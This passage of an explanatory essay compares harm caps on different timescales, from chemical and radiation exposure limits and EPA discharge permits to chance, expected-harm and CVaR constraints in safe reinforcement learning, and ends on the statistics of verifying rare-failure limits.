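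The method's weak point is the value of n. HSE relies mainly on tests of the concentration that kills half of a group of animals, and it needs results for several durations to calculate n. Without them, it usually assumes that n is 1. Suppose the only test lasted an hour and the true value is 2. For a 15-minute exposure, the default puts the concentration people can tolerate at four times the tested concentration, when the correct figure is twice. For a four-hour exposure, the default is too cautious, giving a quarter of the tested concentration instead of half. HSE lists the frequent use of this default among the method's limitations.

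The right timescale can also depend on which effect a limit is meant to prevent. In its *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2004), the US National Research Council kept its lowest level for chlorine the same regardless of exposure duration, partly because the response in volunteers seemed to depend on concentration and not on time. A ceiling suits that effect, while HSE's formula with n = 2 suits the severe injuries chlorine causes at higher concentrations.

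### Twenty millisieverts a year, and never more than fifty

Most countries base their radiation rules on limits recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a worker's dose should average at most 20 millisieverts a year over defined five-year periods, and should not exceed 50 in any single year.

Radiation does two kinds of damage. *Stochastic* effects, mainly cancer, become more likely with a higher dose but not more severe. *Deterministic* effects, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose and then get worse as the dose increases. The 20 and 50 millisievert limits apply to the *effective dose*, a weighted total for the whole body, and are meant to keep the risk of stochastic effects tolerable. ICRP sets separate limits for parts of the body, such as 500 millisieverts a year for the skin, to prevent deterministic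 effects. The skin dose is averaged over one square centimetre, however large the exposed area, so that a dose high enough to burn a small patch of skin isn't averaged over the whole body.

Radiation protection usually assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the total dose. If so, 100 millisieverts in one year is as dangerous as 20 in each of five years, and a cap on the total is enough. This assumption explains the long averaging period but not the yearly limit of 50. According to the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, ICRP considered it tolerable for a worker to receive about 1,000 millisieverts over a working life, which is 20 a year for 50 years. ICRP then added the higher limit for single years to allow flexibility. In effect, this limits how quickly a worker may use up the five-year allowance of 100.

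If the "defined" five-year periods are fixed, consecutive blocks, a worker could receive 50 millisieverts in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, a total of 200 in four years, without exceeding either limit. Applying the average limit to *any* five consecutive years would prevent this.

### Two limits from one long-term average

American factories that discharge wastewater also have two limits. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require permits for continuous discharges to state a daily maximum and a monthly average, unless this is impracticable. Permits for public sewage works state weekly and monthly averages instead. For toxic substances, the two timescales match two kinds of harm to aquatic life. *Water Quality Criteria* (1994), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes one maximum concentration for short-term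 effects and another for long-term effects.

In 1991, EPA published a method for calculating the permit limits, and it was still teaching the method in *Calculating Chemical-Specific WQBELs* (2021), a training presentation on limits based on water quality. The method uses a target for the plant's long-term average discharge and an estimate of its day-to-day variation, expressed as the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

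The method assumes that daily concentrations are *lognormal*, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has no negative values and a long tail of high ones, like real discharges. If L is the long-term average, the concentration that the plant stays below on 99% of days is

L × exp(zσ − σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

and z is 2.326, the point below which 99% of a standard bell curve lies. The term σ²/2 is there because the mean of a lognormal distribution is above its median by a factor of exp(σ²/2). With a CV of 0.6, σ is about 0.555 and the 99% level is about 3.11 times the average.

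Averaging n independent samples divides their variance by n, so for averages over several days the method replaces CV² with CV²/n. With four samples a month and a CV of 0.6, the monthly average stays below 1.55 times L in 95% of months (z = 1.645).

Suppose that, after allowing for dilution in the river, a plant's discharge must stay below 100 micrograms per litre to avoid short-term harm and below 50 to avoid long-term harm. EPA's method has three steps:

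1. Find the long-term average that meets each requirement with 99% probability. For the short-term one, this is 100/3.11, or about 32. The long-term requirement applies to four-day averages, whose 99% level is 1.90 times L, so L can be at most 50/1.90, or about 26.
2. Take the lower of the two, 26, as the plant's target.
3. Multiply the target by 3.11 to get a daily maximum of 82, and by 1.55 to get a monthly average limit of 41.

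Both limits are necessary. With only the daily maximum, the plant could discharge 80 every day, far above the long-term requirement of 50. A monthly average alone would let it pass with three samples of zero and one of 160, well above the short-term requirement.

A plant with a more variable discharge needs a lower target:

| CV | Long-term average | Daily maximum | Monthly average, four samples |
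|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26 | 82 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 92 | 34 |

The more erratic plant has a higher daily maximum even though it has to discharge less overall. An inspector who looked only at the daily figure would think its permit was more lenient.

Legally, the plant must never exceed either of the permit's two limits, but the method sets each limit at a level that the plant is expected to exceed occasionally. A plant that exactly achieves its target will exceed the monthly limit in 5% of months, so it has a 46% chance of at least one violation in a year if the months are independent. Its operator has to aim for less than 26 to comply reliably.

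For pollutants that build up in fish and harm the people who eat them, exposure can last a lifetime, so the average matters more than the peaks. In these cases, EPA's method sets the monthly limit first, at the highest concentration consistent with safe long-term exposure. The daily maximum is a multiple of that limit, about 2.01 with the same CV and four samples a month.

### Three workers and three toxic tasks

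In a workshop paper from August 2026, Mertens and colleagues use their scheduling example to compare judging harm on one timescale with judging it on several at once. Three workers share three tasks, and each worker does one task a day for 30 days. The daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise:

| Daily dose before noise | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
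|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The example converts doses into utility using the S-shaped monthly curve described earlier, with its midpoint at 400, and a similar daily curve with its midpoint at 25. Utility falls from almost 1 at low doses to 0 at high ones. The example then adds up the workers' utilities.

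SER applies the monthly curve to each worker's average dose over many months, and ESR applies it to each month's total before averaging. A third criterion, *returns of scalarised rewards* (RSR), applies the daily curve to each day's dose and then adds up the results over the month. RSR suits harm that happens at once, like the injuries in a car collision. The researchers trained one policy under each criterion and a fourth on the product of all three utilities.

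| Criterion | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| RSR (each day) | Mostly kept workers at the tasks that matched their skills |
| ESR (each month) | Switched workers between tasks, keeping all three near 400 a month but sometimes exceeding the daily level |
| SER (long-run average) | Rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400, and sacrificed worker 3 |
| All three multiplied | Did some switching, but gave worker 3 the most toxic task even more often than SER did |

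Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection, and might miss this by looking at only one timescale. They consider the workers safe under RSR and ESR. However, if everyone stays at the task that matches their skill, worker 1 receives 17.5 a day, or 525 a month, well above 400. RSR doesn't capture this because no single day is dangerous.

If we ignore the noise, no schedule can keep all three workers within 400 a month. A worker's dose divided by one minus their skill is the toxicity of the task they did. The three tasks' toxicities add up to 70 + 25 + 10 = 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, whoever does which task. But if every worker received exactly 400, the monthly total would be only 400/0.25 + 400/0.4 + 400/0.8 = 3,100. The fairest schedule gives each worker about 406.

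The formulas in the paper also give a score for each kind of schedule:

| Schedule | Worker 1, monthly dose | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Total monthly utility (at most 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at the matching task | 525 | 300 | 240 | 1.92 |
| Equal doses | 406 | 406 | 406 | 1.40 |
| Worker 3 always does Task 1, the others alternate | 131 | 210 | 1,680 | 1.97 |

Sacrificing worker 3 scores better than equal doses under SER, and it should under ESR too, because the random noise is too small to change a month's utility much. The reported ESR and SER policies may therefore differ because the researchers trained them with different algorithms. The search for the combined policy may also have missed the best one. Without noise, the product of the three utilities is about 10.9 if everyone stays put but only about 7.8 if worker 3 always does Task 1, so a perfect search would not have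 produced a policy that sacrifices worker 3.

The experiments are also weak evidence for other reasons. The problem is invented, the researchers ran each experiment with only three random seeds, and they call the results an illustrative proof of concept. They also acknowledge that multiplying the utilities is a heuristic. Their more general point, that one activity can do harm on several timescales, doesn't depend on these results, and the exposure limits above support it better.

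### Separate limits or one combined score

The exposure rules and the combined policy differ in how they combine timescales. *Air Contaminants*, a standard from Michigan's workplace safety agency (MIOSHA), requires employers to keep each worker's exposure within the average, short-term and ceiling limits it specifies for a substance. Each limit applies separately, so a very low average can't make up for a breach of the ceiling. In a combined score, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another.

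If the employer in the example had to keep every worker's dose within 25 a day and 400 a month, they would find that no schedule is acceptable. Only worker 1 can do Task 1 without exceeding the daily limit, but doing it every day would give worker 1 a monthly dose of 525. By contrast, some schedule always has the highest combined score, so choosing by score always produces a schedule, even if it gives one worker a dose of 1,680.

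Separate limits also make it clear how much has to change. If better ventilation reduced the toxicity of Task 1 from 70 to 62, worker 2 could do it, receiving a dose of 24.8. Worker 1 could then do Task 1 on 20 days of the month and worker 2 on the other 10. With a suitable rotation of the remaining tasks, each of the three workers would receive between 372 and 382 a month, within both limits.

Adding utilities makes the sacrifice possible because worker 3 can lose at most 1 point, however high the dose. Mertens and colleagues multiplied the scores for the three timescales to imitate the logical "and", since a product is zero if any factor is zero. But they had already added the workers' utilities within each timescale, so worker 3's zero did not make the product zero. If they had multiplied the workers' monthly utilities instead, equal doses would have scored 0.10, staying put 0.06 and the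 sacrifice almost exactly zero.

Multiplying utilities together is not a substitute for separate limits. A schedule that gives two workers utilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45, while one that gives both workers 0.65 has a product of about 0.42. If 0.6 is the lowest acceptable utility for any worker, the first schedule is unacceptable even though its product is higher.

Trading one harm for another is reasonable among options that meet every limit. An employer can first rule out the schedules that exceed a limit and then use a combined score to choose from the rest. One limit can also be a minimum and the other a maximum, as in radiotherapy, which Mertens and colleagues mention as another problem with two timescales. If a tumour needs a total dose of at least 60 units and the surrounding organs can tolerate 2 per session, the treatment needs at least 30 sessions. The doctor can then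 choose among the plans that meet both limits by weighing convenience and cost.

A set of hard limits gives no guidance when no option meets all of them and stopping is impossible. ICRPaedia notes that the normal dose limits don't apply to informed volunteers on life-saving missions. An employer who could not stop work or improve the ventilation might choose the schedule whose largest percentage excess over any limit is smallest. With equal doses, worker 2 sometimes exceeds the daily limit by 12%, and the monthly excess is less than 2%. If everyone stays put, worker 1 exceeds the monthly limit by 31%, and under the sacrifice, worker 3 exceeds it by 320%.

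## What happens when each cap is imposed on a learning agent?

A robot that chooses a movement 50 times a second has far too many possible policies to score one at a time. It has to learn by trial and error which ones earn a high reward within the limit. Standard learning methods can handle a cap on expected harm with little change. Under a cap on single outcomes, the robot also has to keep track of the harm it has already done.

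### The standard constraint is an expected-harm cap

Engineers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a budget d. A trial is one run of the task, or *episode*, and its harm X is the total cost of all the steps. The agent has to maximise its expected total reward subject to

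E[X] ≤ d

This cap is popular because it lets the agent plan one step at a time. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the average value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman equation*. An agent can solve it backwards from the last step, or learn V gradually from experience. Many methods enforce the budget by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost. They raise λ while the average cost is above d and lower it when the average is below. Two policies with the same average cost therefore lead to the same adjustment, even if one has rare, extremely costly episodes.

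### Why the cost so far matters

Suppose a delivery robot first crosses a crowded hall, which causes either 0 or 6 units of harm with equal probability. It then chooses between a slow route, with a reward of 1 and no harm, and a fast route, with a reward of 3 and 5 units of harm. If total harm must never exceed 10, the robot can take the fast route after a harmless crossing, for a total of 5, but not after a harmful one, because the total would be 11. The right choice between the same two routes therefore depends on how much harm the crossing caused.

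The Bellman equation gives each place a single value. This is enough when disutility is linear, because the fast route then adds 5 units whatever happened in the hall. If disutility is the square of total harm, the fast route adds 25 after a harmless crossing but 85 (11² − 6²) after a harmful one.

The table shows the highest average reward the robot can earn under three caps.

| Cap on a trip | Robot that knows only its location | Robot that also knows its harm so far |
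|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at most 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm above 10 in at most 10% of trips | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Harm never above 10 | 1 | 2 |

Remembering past harm doesn't help the robot under the expected-harm cap, because always taking the fast route has an expected harm of only 8. Under the chance cap, a robot without a memory can take the fast route on 20% of trips, chosen at random. A robot with a memory can take it after every harmless crossing and after 20% of harmful ones.

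### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The standard repair is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use this to calculate the probability of going over budget. Write q(s, b, h) for that probability when the agent is in state s at step h with b units left. If its policy is to take action a there, then

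q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1)

At the end of the episode, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. This is again a Bellman equation, so the agent can work backwards as before. In the example, the robot leaves the hall with 10 or 4 units of its budget left. The fast route reduces these to 5 or −1, so the final q is 0 or 1, and a robot that always takes the fast route has a 50% chance of exceeding its budget.

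Tracking the remaining budget multiplies the number of states. With a budget of 25 and whole-number costs, each original state becomes 27 states, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 25 and one for "exceeded". With three separate budgets of this size, it becomes 19,683. If later costs count for less, the amounts are no longer whole numbers, so Lu and Yi round the budget down and each cost up. This rounding can overstate a policy's risk but never understate it.

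The same idea works for other utility functions under ESR. In Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, the agent predicts the probability distribution of future returns for each action, adds the return it has already accumulated, and only then applies the utility function and averages. The convergence proof assumes that the utility function has a bounded slope, so it does not cover chance caps, whose utility function has a step at c.

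### Which rankings can each criterion express?

Once the state includes the running total, an ordinary reward can express any ESR objective by giving the agent u(X) at the last step. A chance cap also becomes an ordinary CMDP constraint, with a cost of 1 when the total first passes c and a budget of δ.

No reward of this kind can reproduce SER with a nonlinear utility function. The average reward from a coin toss between two policies is always halfway between their average rewards, but under SER the shoe workshop's coin toss was worth 5 pairs and each of its two outcomes was worth none. If SER is applied only to average harm, a steady policy and an erratic one with the same mean get the same value. Each criterion can therefore express some rankings that the other cannot.

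A hard cap ranks policies lexicographically, first by whether they meet the limit and then by reward. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, notes that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order over several objectives. But an agent that only needs the best policy doesn't need the whole ranking, so Rodriguez-Soto looks for "quasi-representative" utility functions, which have the same top policies as the lexicographic order but may rank the others differently.

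### When there is no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state. With nonlinear utility, such a policy may not exist, even if nothing is random. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent collects (1, 0) on its first step and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Its utility is minus the larger of the first amount's distance from 3.5 and one nineteenth of the second amount's distance from 20.

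| Second choice | Utility counted from the start | Utility counted from the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (3, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The plan that is best at the start is no longer best at the second step, so no policy without randomness is best from both states. As with the delivery robot, this happens because the second calculation leaves out what the agent collected earlier. Rodriguez-Soto also proves that under SER, even if the utility function is smooth and always increases with each amount, there may be no policy, random or not, that is best from every state.

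Jumps in the utility function can cause a worse problem, because there may be no best policy even from a single state. Suppose an agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its utility is the first amount plus twice the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first amount is above zero. If it chooses (1, 0) with probability k, its SER score is 3 − k for any k above zero, but only 2 if k is zero. No k is best, because a smaller k above zero always scores higher, but zero itself loses the bonus.

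The caps say "at most" instead of "less than" so that a best policy can exist. Suppose more harm brought more reward. If expected harm had to be less than 10, a policy with an expected harm of 9.9 would be better than one with 9.8, one with 9.99 would be better still, and no policy would be best. If expected harm can be at most 10, the best policy can have an expected harm of exactly 10.

Under ESR, a jump is harmless if an episode can unfold in only finitely many ways, because expected utility then changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. The problem can return in a task without a deadline. Suppose an agent must do a harmful job at some point, and each step of delay halves how much the harm counts. Waiting one more step is always better, but the agent can't wait forever, so no policy is optimal.

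In practice, a policy that scores very close to the best possible score is good enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent can find one.

### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested how agents trained under an expected-harm cap behave in their worst episodes, using a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a robot must complete its task among hazards, and each safety rule it breaks adds one unit of harm per step. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body must move forward, and each step above a speed limit adds one unit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a budget of 25 units.

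After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst, which gives the CVaR for the worst 10%. They called a policy "tail-safe" if this figure was also at most 25, a stricter requirement than the one the standard methods train for.

They first tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, and later compared two of these with a method of their own on four. The paper's two tables of results contain 21 navigation entries, most of them averages over several training runs. None is tail-safe, and only three meet the budget even on average:

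| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC, their own method | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

In the last row, CVaR is ten times the mean, allowing for rounding. This is the maximum possible, so practically all the harm happened in the worst tenth of episodes.

These results confirm that a policy can meet an expected-harm cap and still have terrible episodes. But exceeding the average budget as well was more common, and the other 18 results did so. The three results that met the average budget came from policies that had nearly stopped doing the task. On PointGoal1, three other methods earned returns of about 25, with mean costs of about 50.

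### When could the agents control their worst episodes?

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint in navigation:

- The agent learns which states still allow a safe continuation, and pursues reward only in those states.
- The agent's state includes its remaining budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget has run out.
- The price λ responds to the worst of the last ten episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, instead of to the mean alone.
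- The agent predicts a distribution of future costs for each action, and pays a penalty based on its upper end.

They made 38 training runs and measured 17 of the resulting policies, including one without constraints, on PointGoal1 in the same way as before. None of the 17 was tail-safe. As the constraints became stricter, returns fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. Including the budget in the state makes it possible to express the right policy, but these agents still did not find one.

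Locomotion tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC, which penalises the worst part of the predicted costs and explores optimistically, was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. On HalfCheetah, it had no violations and a return of 2,868. Two standard methods had returns about 10% higher on average, but their mean costs were 308 and 548.

A version of OQ-SAC that penalised *average* predicted cost instead of the worst costs was also tail-safe on both tasks where it was tested. So was SAC-Lagrangian on the same two tasks when trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though there was only one training run per setting. Lowering an expected-harm cap can therefore protect against bad episodes in practice, even when the cap is still too high to guarantee this. CVaR can be ten times the mean, so only a mean of 2.5 or less would guarantee a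 CVaR of at most 25.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that agents controlled their worst episodes only when they could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every test episode of one OQ-SAC policy stayed within the budget, with a median return of 2,931. On the navigation task PointGoal2, safe episodes received almost no reward. A plausible reason is that a robot can run just below a speed limit and lose little reward, whereas hazards may lie on the way to a goal.

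To test this within one task, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

More hazards generally made the worst episodes worse, but each row comes from a single training run, and the result for two hazards does not fit the pattern. The two-hazard policy exceeds the budget less often than the one-hazard policy, yet its CVaR is almost three times as high. An 8% cap on the chance of exceeding 25 would permit the two-hazard policy and forbid the one-hazard policy, while a CVaR cap of 50 would do the opposite.

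The evidence does not establish what makes bad episodes controllable. At least one agent controlled them in every locomotion task and none did in any navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Training may also have been too short, as most runs lasted a million steps.

### Capping the probability directly

Lu and Yi's method gives the strongest guarantee for a chance cap. The agent samples what happens after each action in each state. It uses these samples to estimate the transition probabilities and a range of values for them that is consistent with the data. It then uses the recursion for q to calculate each policy's probability of exceeding the budget, assuming the most dangerous values in the range at every step. Among the policies whose calculated probability is within the cap, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

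With high probability, the chosen policy meets the real chance cap, and its reward is within a small amount ε of the best policy that passes a slightly stricter test with a margin of ρ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is proportional to the number of state–action pairs times

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)

where γ, the *discount factor*, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Halving the margin ρ quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no method can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The first term is the same as for learning without any cap, so a chance cap need not make the reward harder to estimate.

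The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, and that each action has only a few possible results. It also assumes that a solver can find the best policy that passes, which may take an impractical amount of computing. Finally, the agent must be able to sample any action in any state, which is easy in a simulator but too dangerous on a working power grid.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of too much overload on the lines could be at most 15%. They compared it with a cap on expected overload that was low enough to guarantee the 15% limit by Markov's inequality. The best policy under the chance cap had a return of 4.464, and the best under the expected cap had 4.455, so substituting the simpler cap lowered the return by only 0.2%. But the expected cap needed far more data. With 5,000 samples per state–action pair, the chance-cap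 method found its best policy in all 60 trials, while the expected-cap method could not certify any policy even with 10,000.

The paper also describes a version that learns from whole episodes without estimating transition probabilities. It tests its final policy on new episodes and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. With high probability, any policy it accepts is safe, but it is not guaranteed to find an acceptable one.

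### A cost for every unsafe step

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the expected-harm cap but chooses the cost so that the cap also limits the probability of any unsafe step. In an episode of n steps, a safe step costs −δ/n and an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/n, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ.

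This can be much stricter than the chance cap itself. Suppose δ is 1% and every fall leaves a robot in an unsafe position for 100 steps. The robot may then fall in at most 0.01% of episodes, while the chance cap would allow 1%.

Discounting, by contrast, weakens the guarantee. Learning worked better in the study when later steps counted for less. But if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the paper's formula guarantees only that at most about 30% of 500-step episodes contain a violation, even though δ is still 1%. Tightening the cap restores the original guarantee.

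The paper also proves a guarantee for the training period. If the first policy is safe, later ones will probably stay within the cap or exceed it by only a small amount, which depends on errors in the agent's estimates. The guarantee requires small updates and many episodes. To estimate a violation probability to within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of error at each update, the formula requires about 88,000 episodes per update. Estimating how to improve the policy requires many more.

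The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet these conditions. They also replaced the direct chance constraint with a smoothed version of the per-step cost, because the direct version tended to stall learning. This may be because an agent learns little from a score that changes only when an episode goes from safe to unsafe.

Researchers trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly between obstacles. In simulation, the humanoid broke its safety limits much less often than one trained without limits, and eventually earned a similar reward when walking. In the squatting task, standard training with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as training with limits, but the right size of penalty varied from task to task.

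The trained policies then worked on real robots without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. This is better evidence of practical use than Lu and Yi's simulated grid. But a few successful flights cannot confirm that the 1% limit holds, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover the policies used in those flights.

### CVaR over steps instead of episodes

Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to single steps. Their constraint pools the steps of all episodes, gives later steps less weight, and limits the average over the worst fraction of steps. For a running robot, it might limit the average speed in the fastest 10% of steps.

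With this constraint, the agent doesn't need to remember past costs. The cut-off t in the CVaR formula is a single number, and once it is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average over steps. Any standard method can then train the agent, while an outer loop adjusts t and the multiplier λ. But the constraint ignores how bad steps are distributed over episodes. A hundred bad steps in one episode count the same as one bad step, at the same stage, in each of a hundred episodes.

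Lee and colleagues prove that enforcing the constraint through a penalty achieves the same best result as enforcing it directly, provided that for every cut-off t near the best one, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. If the inner training comes close enough to the best policy each time, their algorithm converges to a point where small changes to t no longer help. This does not guarantee that the solution is the best overall, or that every policy during training is safe.

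They compared their method with an agent trained without constraints on four simulated navigation tasks:

| Task | Cost without constraints | Cost with CVaR constraint | Return without constraints | Return with CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent's return was 89% lower than the unconstrained agent's on Button and 35–38% lower on Circle and Goal, but it was higher on Push. The Button result fits Tetteh and Fleming's finding that agents earn almost no return when they navigate safely. The Goal result does not, since an agent with no violations still earned more than half of the unconstrained return. Longer training may partly explain this difference, because Lee and colleagues trained on Goal for 10 million steps, ten times as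 many as Tetteh and Fleming. Each of these figures is an average over only ten episodes, too few to reveal a rare disaster, and all the tests were in simulation.

### Two guarantees that are easy to misread

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a nonlinear function to each episode's cost before averaging, which is the ESR order. It also specifies a reference distribution of acceptable costs. While the costs of the agent's recent episodes stay close enough to this distribution, the agent learns to earn more reward. If they drift too far from it, the agent learns only to reduce cost.

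Chemingui and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to the tail, but it first replaces every cost above the budget with the budget itself. With a budget of 25, it therefore treats an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 1,000. Like a chance cap, the method can limit how often an agent exceeds its budget but not by how much.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts a cap on expected cost. Its agent draws many possible models of how its surroundings behave and chooses a policy that keeps expected cost within the limit in all of them. The paper guarantees safety "with high probability" throughout learning, but this is not a chance cap. The probability refers to the agent's uncertainty about the world, not to the share of episodes that turn out safely. If the regulator's limit were an expected harm of 10, such an agent could be almost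 certain of meeting it and still run Option B, with its accident of 500 units once a century.

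## Can anyone check that a cap is being met?

Engineers can run a simulated robot through a million episodes, but a regulator may have to judge a chemical plant on a few years of records. The regulator may have a single outcome, a sample of outcomes, or only an estimate from a model of the plant. The type of cap determines how useful each is.

### What a single outcome reveals

If a facility causes 11 units of harm in a year, it has broken a sure cap of 10, and no statistics are needed to show this. A year under the cap doesn't prove that the cap will hold, because the next year may be worse. That proof has to come from facts about the facility itself, such as the size of a tank that limits how much oil can spill.

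Expected-harm caps and chance caps restrict a probability distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Options B and D each break one of the regulator's caps, yet both cause no harm in at least 99% of years. A facility can also have a bad year without breaching a cap. If 1,000 facilities each have a 0.1% chance of causing more than 10 units of harm in a year, they all meet the chance cap, but on average one of them exceeds 10 units every year.

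One very bad outcome can still be strong evidence that a facility is exceeding the expected-harm cap. A facility that meets the cap has at most a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000 units or more of harm in a year, so if it does this in its first year, its claim to meet the cap becomes hard to believe. An accident of 100 units is much weaker evidence, since a facility that meets the cap could have a 10% chance of causing one in a year.

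### The rule of three

Suppose an activity has gone through n independent trials without a failure, where a failure means harm above c. If the probability of failure is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. An upper bound on p with 95% confidence is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

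p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without a death or complication. After 100 such operations, the risk could still be 3%.

An operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure probability is at most 0.1%. If each trial is one year of operation, that means 3,000 years at one facility, or one year at 3,000 facilities that are alike and independent. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 4,700 trials in total.

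This test also rejects many safe facilities. A facility with a failure probability of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A facility would need a failure probability of about 0.0035%, or 1/28 of the cap, to have a 90% chance of passing.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if nobody looked carefully for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If inspectors notice only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

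The rule can also be too pessimistic. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes the rule for some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. A reaction that never occurred in trials with 300 patients gets an upper limit of 1%, however rare it is.

Combining several bounds adds to the pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten independent parts fails, and each part has passed 3,000 tests. Adding the ten parts' bounds of 0.1% gives a bound of 1% for the machine. But the probability that all ten parts pass all their tests depends on the sum of their failure probabilities, so the same data support a bound of about 0.1% for the whole machine.

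### A billion hours without a failure

By the rule of three, confirming the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft.

The limit is defensible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many such systems.

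Engineers can measure how physical parts wear out, and separate parts often fail independently. Software fails because of design mistakes that are present from the start but have no effect until an unusual input triggers them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

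Repairing the program after each failure would take too long to reach the 10⁻⁹ target. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly ran a program until it failed and then removed the bug. Six repairs cut the failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the target, but the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

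Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using *Bayesian* statistics, which starts with a degree of belief, the *prior*, and updates it with evidence. For someone who begins with no relevant knowledge, they calculate the probability that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, as

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program thus has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. A person who wants even odds of a billion more hours has to watch it run for a billion hours first. A strong prior can replace some of this testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, a thousand hours of testing supports a median life of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed that figure already.

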